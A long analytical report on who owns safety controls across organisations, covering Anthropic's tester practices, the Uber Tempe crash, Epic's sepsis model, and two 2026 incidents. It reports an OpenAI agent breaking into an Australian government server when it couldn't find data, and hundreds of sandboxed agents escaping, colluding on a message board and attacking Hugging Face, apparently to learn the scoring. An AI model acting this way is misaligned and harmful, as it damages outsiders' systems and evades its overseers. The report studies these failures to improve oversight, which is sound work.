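Anthropic published a set of practices on 31 August and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. It has resumed external tests on that basis and follows the practices internally.

| Check | Who does it, according to the practices |
|---|---|
| Verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed | Nobody named |
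| Have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision | Evaluation partners |
| Confirm that the exercise is solvable | Evaluation partners |
| State in every prompt what is in and out of scope | Nobody named |
| Monitor runs live, alert a human and end any run that breaks the rules | Evaluators |
| Decide whether a test that needs internet access can go ahead safely | Anthropic and the evaluator together |

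The practices are sensible, and several respond directly to the incidents. Asking a model to look for ways out could reveal hidden routes like the one in the Mythos 5 case. Checking that an exercise is solvable matters because two of the models turned to the internet after they failed to reach their simulated targets. Another practice is to tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, which may be untrue.

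However, the check at the centre of this case has no named owner. Anthropic writes only that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins". Because outside testers have to commit to the practices, a tester would reasonably conclude that the task is theirs, but Anthropic's staff could also do it. The published text doesn't require anyone to send Anthropic the result, so Anthropic might not find out if a tester skipped the check.

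A fuller assignment would make the tester responsible for the check and a named person at Anthropic accountable for seeing the result. No run could start without that result. The private agreements may already contain something like this. Time could still be a problem, since the practices recommend extensive escape testing before a set of runs and Irregular typically has two or three days for the whole job.

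OpenAI has announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers, covering isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and requests for internet access. Such requests will probably continue, because some tests are less realistic without a connection. Those tests have no sealed network to verify, so someone has to decide which outside systems a model may reach and watch whether it stays within those limits. Under Anthropic's practices, the developer and the tester make that decision jointly, so each could still expect the other to object.

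## What do other incidents show about the missing control?

In the Irregular incidents, the missing control was one simple check between two companies. Four other well-documented cases involve different parties and failures: a death caused by an automated test car, an inaccurate warning model in hospitals, a breach of an Australian government website, and a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The judgements below about which method would have raised each gap follow the fair test's rules as far as the public record allows, but no second analyst has checked them.

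### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. An Uber employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame.

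Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such situations, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if hard braking could no longer prevent the crash. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact.

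#### The safeguards around the car

The Volvo came with factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo had helped to make that possible. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's commands took priority. The two systems ran together when testing resumed that December.

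Volvo later simulated how its own braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research in the UK repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

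With Volvo's braking off, the car's safety depended heavily on the operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. After a new tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. NTSB investigators concluded that Uber had not done enough about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. This operator spent 34% of her driving time on public roads looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

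A camera in the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Lack of time doesn't explain this well, because the Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, or about 16 each, and reviewing ten minutes of footage per operator would have taken each supervisor less than three hours a week.

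Uber's group employed more than 1,000 people, but none had the sole job of assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Oversight outside the company was weaker still. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, and Uber didn't apply. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to write safety self-assessments but didn't require or evaluate them. NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but NTSB investigators thought this division was hard to apply when software does the driving. California had adopted rules on such tests in 2014, so a state could have acted without waiting for NHTSA.

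| Control | Who had the task | What went wrong | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Uber, after disabling Volvo's | Uber relied on the operator to brake | Control assumed to be elsewhere |
| Second person in the car | Uber | Uber removed the position | Lapsed control |
| Watching the road | Operator | She watched a show, in a job where attention tends to fade | Partly an owner without means |
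| Reviewing the footage | Uber's supervisors | They rarely did it | None of the four |
| Approving the tests | Nobody | Neither regulator required approval | Unassigned control |

The supervisors had the authority, the footage and probably the time to do the task, so the risk had an owner. They neglected the task, which left a control gap. Methods for finding missing owners offer little protection against this kind of neglect.

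#### What an analysis in 2017 could have found

A suitable date for the fair test is September 2017, just before Uber began removing the second person. In an FMEA, the team could have listed "emergency braking does not act" as a failure, entered the operator as the existing control and given that control a good detection score. The note-taking tool's vendor made the same mistake with the clinician. STPA's third step is stricter because it counts "the system does not brake hard while a pedestrian is in the car's path" as an unsafe control action, which the analyst can't delete just because a human is there as a backup. Reversing that action gives a requirement that either Uber's software or Volvo's must brake.

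STPA would have been less certain to reveal the unwatched footage. The supervisors had a source of feedback, so the cell in step 2 would not have been empty. The problem would have appeared only in step 4, where the analyst considers why a controller might ignore correct feedback.

Applying STECA to Arizona's 2015 executive order could have revealed the gap in the state's control. The order required someone to be able to direct the vehicle if necessary, but it didn't require developers to apply before testing. An analyst checking for complete control loops would have asked how the state's transport department would learn that a test was unsafe.

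Most of these findings were about Uber itself, so the company didn't need a supplier's permission to look for the problems. But with no safety plan or dedicated safety manager, nobody there clearly had the job of commissioning an analysis.

After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department and put two people back in each car. Another developer has since acquired its self-driving group. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to Uber as closed in 2024, but gives no closing date for the recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona to require and evaluate safety plans.

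### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Researchers then began testing it on their own patients, including a team at Michigan Medicine that published its evaluation in 2021. Several of these outside evaluations found that the model performed poorly.

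The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of Epic's first model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is strong. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from another hospital's result how well the model would work on its own wards.

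*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions three possible reasons for the poor results. The model may not have transferred well between hospitals. Epic's own tests may have compared its scores with a record of sepsis that didn't match clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little.

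#### Who should have checked it

The parties were Epic, the hospitals and the clinicians who received the alerts. The missing control was a test of the model on each hospital's own patients, before the hospital relied on it and periodically afterwards. Wong and colleagues say the institutions that use the model should run this test, and note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them internally.

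In hospitals that took Epic's tests as sufficient, local testing was a control assumed to be elsewhere. In others, nobody may have thought of testing locally, which would make it an unassigned control. The published evaluations don't show how common each case was, because they measure the model's accuracy and not what hospital managers believed.

Small hospitals may also have too few cases to measure the model's detection rate precisely. Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis in a year and the model flags 30 of them, or 60%. The true detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The hospital would need several years of data, or partners with similar patients, to get a precise estimate.

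An analyst using STPA would probably have found the issue in step 2. One responsibility is to stop using the alerts, or change their settings, if they miss too many patients. The hospital is the obvious controller, and the analyst has to ask how it would know the alerts were missing too many. Clinicians notice false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert, so somebody has to search the records for patients the model failed to flag. Unlike the hospital in the note-taking example, these hospitals already had the records they needed.

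An FMEA or HAZOP could have reached the same point by considering the failure "no alert for a patient with sepsis". But the team might have written that clinicians would recognise sepsis anyway and stopped there. A RACI chart with Epic's name beside "validate the model" might have appeared complete.

#### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that addressed some of the criticisms and that hospitals can adjust with their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems, including the University of Michigan. All four had adjusted the new model to their patients beforehand. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers set each to flag 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

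| Range across the four systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still did not develop sepsis. Hospitals also still needed local checks, because catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases.

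The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Some of them may have tested the first version and found that it works for their patients. At each of the others, someone needs to decide when to retire it, and that task can go unassigned as easily as the original check.

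### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without its full set of safeguards. One task was to find the government's spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way to run commands on the website's server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

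OpenAI discovered the breach only because it began reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face incident in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
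| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

Most of the delay came before the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, the period on which public criticism has concentrated. For up to 54 days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed either. Live monitoring of the agent's activity was therefore another missing or ineffective control. If it had caught the June breach immediately, OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards before the Hugging Face attack.

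The notice was also poor. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for cyber security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox daily and took almost 36 hours to see the notice. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or similar keys, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its credentials.

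OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident.

#### Who had the duty to notify?

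Only OpenAI knew about the breach, so in practice only OpenAI could give notice. Whether it had a legal duty to do so is much less clear. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, compare the main rules on AI incidents:

| Rule | Deadline for developers | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | Narrow definition of a critical safety incident |
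| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same definition |
| The EU's AI Act | Without undue delay | Whether a hack without serious harm is a "serious incident" |

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents, and Fischer and Presta judge that no incident so far has clearly met the states' definition. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cyber security breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Even a clear duty to report to a regulator would not necessarily have helped Services Australia, because the agency could not have used a report to officials in California or Brussels to fix the vulnerability in its Canberra server unless somebody passed it on.

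GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change would cover the setting of the Medicare breach. The brief appeared on 18 September, a day before the news had reached the prime minister's office. It also calls for:

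- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer
- rules on what data developers must preserve
- a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- follow-up to make sure that developers fix the failures and that the whole industry learns from them

Being able to trace agents would help an organisation that detects an intruder work out whom to call. But none of the brief's seven recommendations would specifically require anyone to tell an organisation that an agent has entered its system. That duty needs to specify a deadline, a suitable recipient and the minimum content of the notice, because the email to Services Australia fell short on all three.

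A broad duty to report near misses could produce so many reports that a regulator with a small staff would miss the serious ones. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If one run in a million produced a possible near miss, each billion runs would yield 1,000 reports. A workable rule would need a threshold that includes the Medicare breach but excludes an agent that merely tries a locked page.

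#### Would a method have raised it?

The duty to notify was partly unassigned. OpenAI acted as though it was responsible for notifying others, but there was no clear rule about when it had to do so or whom it had to tell. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

Most of the methods are weak here because they cover only the parties to a deployment. Services Australia wasn't a party, since it had no part in building, testing or running the model. It would have had no column in a RACI chart and no row in a grid of the parties' connections. The agent could visit so many websites that nobody could have listed every operator in advance.

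An STPA analyst could have dealt with this by drawing "operators of outside websites" as a single controller. Damage to outsiders' systems is a plausible loss for a model that browses the internet without its full safeguards. Only the operator can repair a broken website, so the analyst would have to ask how the operator would learn of the problem, and would find that no feedback reaches them. This works only if the analyst includes people outside the deployment.

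HAZOP would have been useful only if OpenAI already had a written procedure that included the step "notify the affected organisation". The guide word "late" would then have led reviewers to a deadline for that step, and "other than" would have led them to consider that the message might go to the wrong inbox.

Since the breach, OpenAI has added network restrictions, expanded monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access, as Gibson reports. The Australian government has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

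### The Hugging Face breach

By contrast, the main control in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had an owner. OpenAI was running agents in sandboxes for a cybersecurity evaluation and was responsible for keeping them there. The agents escaped through a software flaw that was unknown at the time.

METR investigated with OpenAI's agreement and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

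An ownership analysis would have added little to the design of the sandbox. A RACI chart would have correctly listed OpenAI for containment, and STPA would have found a controller with the authority to build and change the sandbox. An FMEA could have listed "sandbox lets an agent out" as a failure, but no team could have described a flaw that nobody had discovered, and finding such flaws is a job for security testers.

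The analysis could still have been useful. Engineers expect software to contain flaws, even if they don't know about a particular one. An analyst who wrote "an agent gets out of the sandbox" as a scenario would then have had to ask who would notice and who could stop the run. The same applies to the message board. Someone needed to watch for communication between agents that were meant to be separate, and to have the power to halt them. Hundreds of agents were involved, so there were many chances to detect the attack.

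If nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the agents, the analysis could have revealed an unassigned control in the second line of defence. If staff were assigned to monitor them but the monitoring failed, the analysis might have listed the people responsible without changing the outcome. METR's figures show that isolation between agents failed on a large scale, but the number of agents alone doesn't show whether monitoring was missing or ineffective.

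The state of California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the allegation is right, the unknown flaw explains how the agents got out, but not why so much depended on one barrier.

More is known about how this incident was reported than about reporting in the Medicare case, but the rules were no clearer. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged its disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. The AI Act may not have required a report, since the attack caused no death, injury or disruption to critical infrastructure. OpenAI also published a technical report and let METR investigate, so other developers could learn from the case. Both steps were voluntary,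 and GovAI points out that the limited scope of such investigations left important questions open.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | Main parties | Missing or failed control | Kind of gap | Step most likely to raise it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Uber, Volvo, operator, two regulators | Emergency braking that didn't rely on the operator | Control assumed to be elsewhere | STPA step 3: "brake" not given | Somebody at Uber has the job of doing the analysis |
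| Epic | Epic, hospitals, clinicians | Testing the model on local patients | Assumed to be elsewhere or unassigned | STPA step 2: feedback on missed cases | The hospital can spare an analyst |
| Medicare | OpenAI, Services Australia, regulators | Prompt notice to the affected agency | Partly unassigned | STPA step 2: feedback to website operators | The diagram includes outsiders |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Containment of the agents | None: OpenAI owned it | STPA step 4: who notices an escape? | Nobody already has that task |

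STPA appears in every row partly because it requires analysts to answer questions about both the controller and the feedback, but the table also reflects hindsight. An Uber analyst in 2017 might have accepted the operator's three weeks of training as enough. The conditions in the last column are also hard to meet. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and in the Medicare case, an analyst would have had to think of organisations with no connection to OpenAI.

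In all four cases, one organisation could have closed the most important gap largely by itself. Uber could have kept the second operator, a large hospital could have tested Epic's model, and OpenAI could have monitored its agents and telephoned Canberra. The invented hospital is in a harder position because one company knows about the model change and others know about the notes. Such cases may be rarer, or just harder to see. An investigator can reconstruct a car crash from one company's data, but a slow rise in wrong doses across five organisations may never be investigated as an incident.

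Four cases chosen because they are well documented can't establish a success rate for any method. None of them is a deployment in which every control was in place, so they provide no evidence about false alarms either. Even if the four had been a random sample and a method had clearly caught the gap in each, the evidence would be weak, because a method that works only half the time would still catch all four gaps in one out of 16 such samples.

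## Who can run an analysis that crosses company boundaries?

Every method described so far needs information about the whole deployment, which usually no single party has. The analysis is itself an unassigned control unless someone is responsible for assembling that information from several companies' documents and acting on the result.

### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing further. For example, a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which takes its readings from thermometers that other people own.

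To assess a risk, someone has to understand both how the AI model works and how people use it, not just who the other parties are. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no party knows or controls enough of both the model and its use. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach to governing such supply chains.

That conclusion seems too strong for the hospital, whose chain is short. The vendor can ask the developer about model changes and the hospital about wrong doses, because it deals directly with both. The objection is more serious for chains that form while the system is running. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes AI agents that call outside web services as they work. The operator of such a service may not know that an AI system depends on it.

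A company may also be unable to see parts of the AI system itself. *Position is Power* (2025) discusses system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model. Several companies in a chain can each add their own, and each sees only what it added. A developer might tell its model to be cautious about stating drug doses, while the vendor tells it to record every dose. The vendor would see odd notes but not the developer's instruction that caused them.

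Public information can help an analyst decide whom to put on the diagram. The map of AI supply chains by Cen and colleagues describes each relationship in one sentence and links to its source. They call this mapping a necessary step towards accountability, but an analyst who reads that one company supplies a model to another still doesn't know who tests the updates.

### Why engineers look to the next company

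People are limited by what they can see and also by what they consider their job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who develop AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but generally saw preventing it as a job for someone outside their own team.

Where participants placed responsibility depended partly on their position in the chain. One, whose work was far from any particular use, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain built translation demonstrations from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software, and he expected the client deploying the finished service to deal with biased translations. Closer to the users,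 a technical lead at a virtual reality company was relieved that programme managers handled the customers.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that programmers can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it encourages people to treat anything outside their part as outside their responsibility. Growth makes the problem worse. One participant knew all his current clients but doubted he could keep track of 10,000.

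Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and the study didn't look for missing safety tasks. It does suggest how conscientious people can come to assume that a control exists elsewhere. In one case, seeing the people affected made a difference. A developer watched footage of garment workers on 15-hour shifts, whose movements a client wanted to track, and her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Showing engineers at the AI developer a few wrong doses from real notes might similarly achieve more than sending them a questionnaire.

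### Five candidates for the job

| Candidate | What it can see | Whom it can compel | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patients, notes and staff workload | Its staff, and the vendor by contract | Safer care | Answering for faults it can't fix |
| Product vendor | The tool, and its dealings with both neighbours | Its staff, and the developer if the vendor is a big customer | One analysis that serves many hospitals | Finding expensive flaws in its own product |
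| Model developer | The model and planned changes | Anyone who wants access to the model | Fewer failures in products built on it | Responsibility for uses it knows little about |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the parties disclose | Nobody, unless contracts require cooperation | Fees and reputation | Blame for a missed hazard, and pressure from whoever pays |
| Regulator | Reports, and documents it demands | Parties within its legal powers | A safer public | Blame for deployments it has cleared |

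The hospital has the best reason to want the analysis but little bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a large AI provider depends very little on any one customer. It can offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service. Hospitals that buy together would have a better chance of getting different terms.

The developer has more power, as Anthropic showed when it made outside testers commit to its new practices. But if it had 10,000 business customers, one person spending a working day on each would need about 45 years, at 220 working days a year.

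An outside assessor could hear from rival companies in confidence, but someone has to hire it and arrange its access. A regulator can demand answers but usually gets involved late, and Reed and colleagues expect supervision after the event to become ineffective as AI systems act more autonomously. Regulators would probably achieve more by requiring someone else to do the analysis than by doing it themselves.

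The vendor is probably the best party to lead, since it deals with both the model developer and the hospitals and can reuse the work. Suppose a full analysis takes 150 hours, with 120 spent on the tool and the model and 30 on the individual hospital. Fifty hospitals working separately would spend 7,500 hours. If the vendor did the common part once, the total would be 120 + (50 × 30) = 1,620 hours. Because the vendor has a product to sell, each hospital should still do its own 30 hours and decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

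*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, accepts that one party should have primary responsibility before a product goes on sale, because this avoids duplicated work. But it argues that rigid roles become counterproductive after that, because unforeseen harms are likely and responsibility is more diffuse. This is a good argument for expecting all five parties to report problems, since any of them might notice first. It is a less convincing argument for sharing a specific task like the re-test, which needs a single owner.

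### What EU law assigns and leaves open

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. If the hospital were in the EU and its tool were high-risk, the vendor would be the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The current text (*Article 25*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk) has explicitly named AI models since an amendment in July 2026. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

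The vendor and the developer would therefore need a written agreement, but the hospital would not be a party to it. Article 25 also doesn't mention notice of a model change. The vendor could argue that such notice is necessary because the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. Schnurr includes updates in the information suppliers may need to share, and thinks suppliers should ideally send it unprompted, since a customer can't ask about a change it doesn't know of. That is a sensible reading of the law, but it isn't stated in the Act.

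Longer chains create another difficulty because Article 25(4), on its face, calls for a direct agreement between the provider and every supplier. A vendor that rents the model through a cloud company may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr would have each company obtain information from its own suppliers and pass it on, and would limit Article 25(4) duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This is more practical, but the developer would then owe the vendor nothing under Article 25(4), and the notice would depend on the cloud company's own contract. Schnurr's project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which might prefer narrower duties, although the views are his alone.

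A hospital also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A hospital wouldn't become a provider just by organising a hazard analysis, because that isn't one of the three conditions.

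Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary support and the "necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. This comes close to requiring a risk owner with the means to act. According to Steptoe's summary, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), deployers must also monitor the system, warn others of risks and suspend its use if necessary.

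None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

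It is also unclear whether the hospital's tool would be high-risk. Under the same amending law, AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency is not a safety component, and a note-taking tool could fit that description. But the tool might still qualify as a medical device, and the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the high-risk test for regulated products broadly, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). If the tool is not high-risk, Articles 25(4) and 26 don't apply to it, and the parties have to settle nearly everything by contract.

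### A duty without the evidence to meet it

A party can have a clear legal duty and still lack the information to carry it out. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Jankov and Piernot observe that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version or settings. Without those records, it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed result. The supplier may have better logs, but Schnurr notes that a company using a hosted model typically has no access to them.

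Suppose the hospital discovers the rise in wrong doses five days after the model changed. At 400 notes a day, it has 2,000 notes to recheck, which takes 100 hours at three minutes each. If nobody recorded the model version, the hospital doesn't know when the change happened. Going back 60 days to be safe would mean rechecking 24,000 notes, which would take 1,200 hours.

Settling who has the duty can also distract teams from gathering evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that spend weeks debating whether they are a provider or a deployer and then go no further. They must still be able to show how they use and monitor each system and who is told about problems.

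Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that responsibility makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control. A contract can bring the two together by requiring notice of a model change and continued access to the old model. The notice gives the hospital knowledge it can act on, and the continued access gives the vendor some control over when the change takes effect.

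### Reasons to refuse, and some replies

A developer may regard its test results and its model's weaknesses as trade secrets and not want to reveal them. But the date of a model change is hardly sensitive, and the vendor can test the finished tool without knowing how the model works. For more sensitive material, Schnurr suggests disclosure to a regulator or to a trusted third party that checks the information and keeps it confidential. Article 25(4) does not provide a separate legal basis for either arrangement, so the parties would have to write the third party's role into their contracts. They should also specify what the third party checks, because the hospital would learn very little about doses in its own notes from an assurance that the developer's testing is "adequate".

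Whoever signs the analysis may be the first to be sued. Legal responsibility for a tool often depends on whether a risk was foreseeable, as Reed and colleagues explain, and a written list of hazards is good evidence that someone foresaw them. Not looking for hazards, as a cautious lawyer might advise, is a poor defence if a court decides that the party should have foreseen the risk anyway. A better approach is for each party to sign only for its own part: the developer for giving notice, the vendor for the test, and the hospital for the decision to use the tool. The parties can also agree that listing a hazard is not an admission of fault, though this wouldn't bind an injured patient.

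An analysis can be worth its cost to the group but not to any one member. Suppose it costs £30,000 and would save the hospital £20,000, the vendor £15,000 and the developer £5,000. The total benefit is £40,000, but no party would pay for the analysis alone. The hospital and the vendor could split the cost through the price of the tool. Suppliers also fear getting many individual requests, which Schnurr considers a real burden for those with many customers. The developer can avoid most of that burden by writing one standard notice and sending it to everyone.

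More duties can produce more documents without making anyone safer. Cobbe and colleagues warned that the draft AI Act could encourage companies to claim compliance they could never achieve, because it made them answerable for parts of the system they didn't control. Widder and Nafus criticise checklists that assume an engineer can see and control everything, and favour stronger working relationships between neighbouring parties in the supply chain. One safeguard is to write clauses that a party can visibly fail, such as one requiring a dose test with a pass mark, because a vendor can satisfy a clause requiring "appropriate monitoring" with a policy document.

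### The clause and the owner that fill the hospital's gap

The hospital already requires a new approval whenever the tool's version number changes. Its contract with the vendor could build on that rule:

> A change to the underlying language model counts as a new version of the tool. The vendor shall not use the new model for the hospital's notes until it has sent the hospital the results of the agreed dose test and the hospital has approved the new version in writing.

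The vendor runs the re-test, and the hospital's clinical safety officer is the named owner of the risk. The officer can refuse the new version or suspend the tool, and the hospital sets aside time for this work.

The vendor can keep its promise only if the developer cooperates, so the chain needs a matching clause further up.

| Task | Who does it | What the contracts must provide |
|---|---|---|
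| Announce a change of model | Developer | 30 days' notice, and access to the old model until the vendor has finished testing and the hospital has decided |
| Re-test the tool | Vendor | An agreed set of test consultations and a pass mark |
| Approve or refuse the new version | Hospital's clinical safety officer | The test results and the right to say no |
| Record the model version with each note | Vendor and records supplier | A version identifier from the developer, and a field for it in the record |

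The test has to be large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose the vendor uses 1,000 simulated consultations in which the correct doses are known. It would expect two errors at the old rate of one wrong dose in 500 notes, and ten at the new rate of one in 100. If six or more errors count as a failure, the worse model would fail about 93% of the time, and a model as good as the old one would fail about 2% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the simulated consultations resemble real ones.

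If the developer refuses to give notice or keep the old model available, the vendor can't promise to test a new model before it is used. The vendor could instead run the dose test every day and switch the tool off after a failure, but the untested model might draft a day's notes before anyone noticed. Out of 400 notes, about four would contain a wrong dose, and the clinicians would have to catch them. If the test used fresh consultations each day, it would also raise a false alarm roughly every two months. The hospital's safety officer decides whether to accept this or choose a vendor with a better contract. The contract should name the officer's post rather than the person, and also name a deputy, because a model can change while the officer is on holiday.
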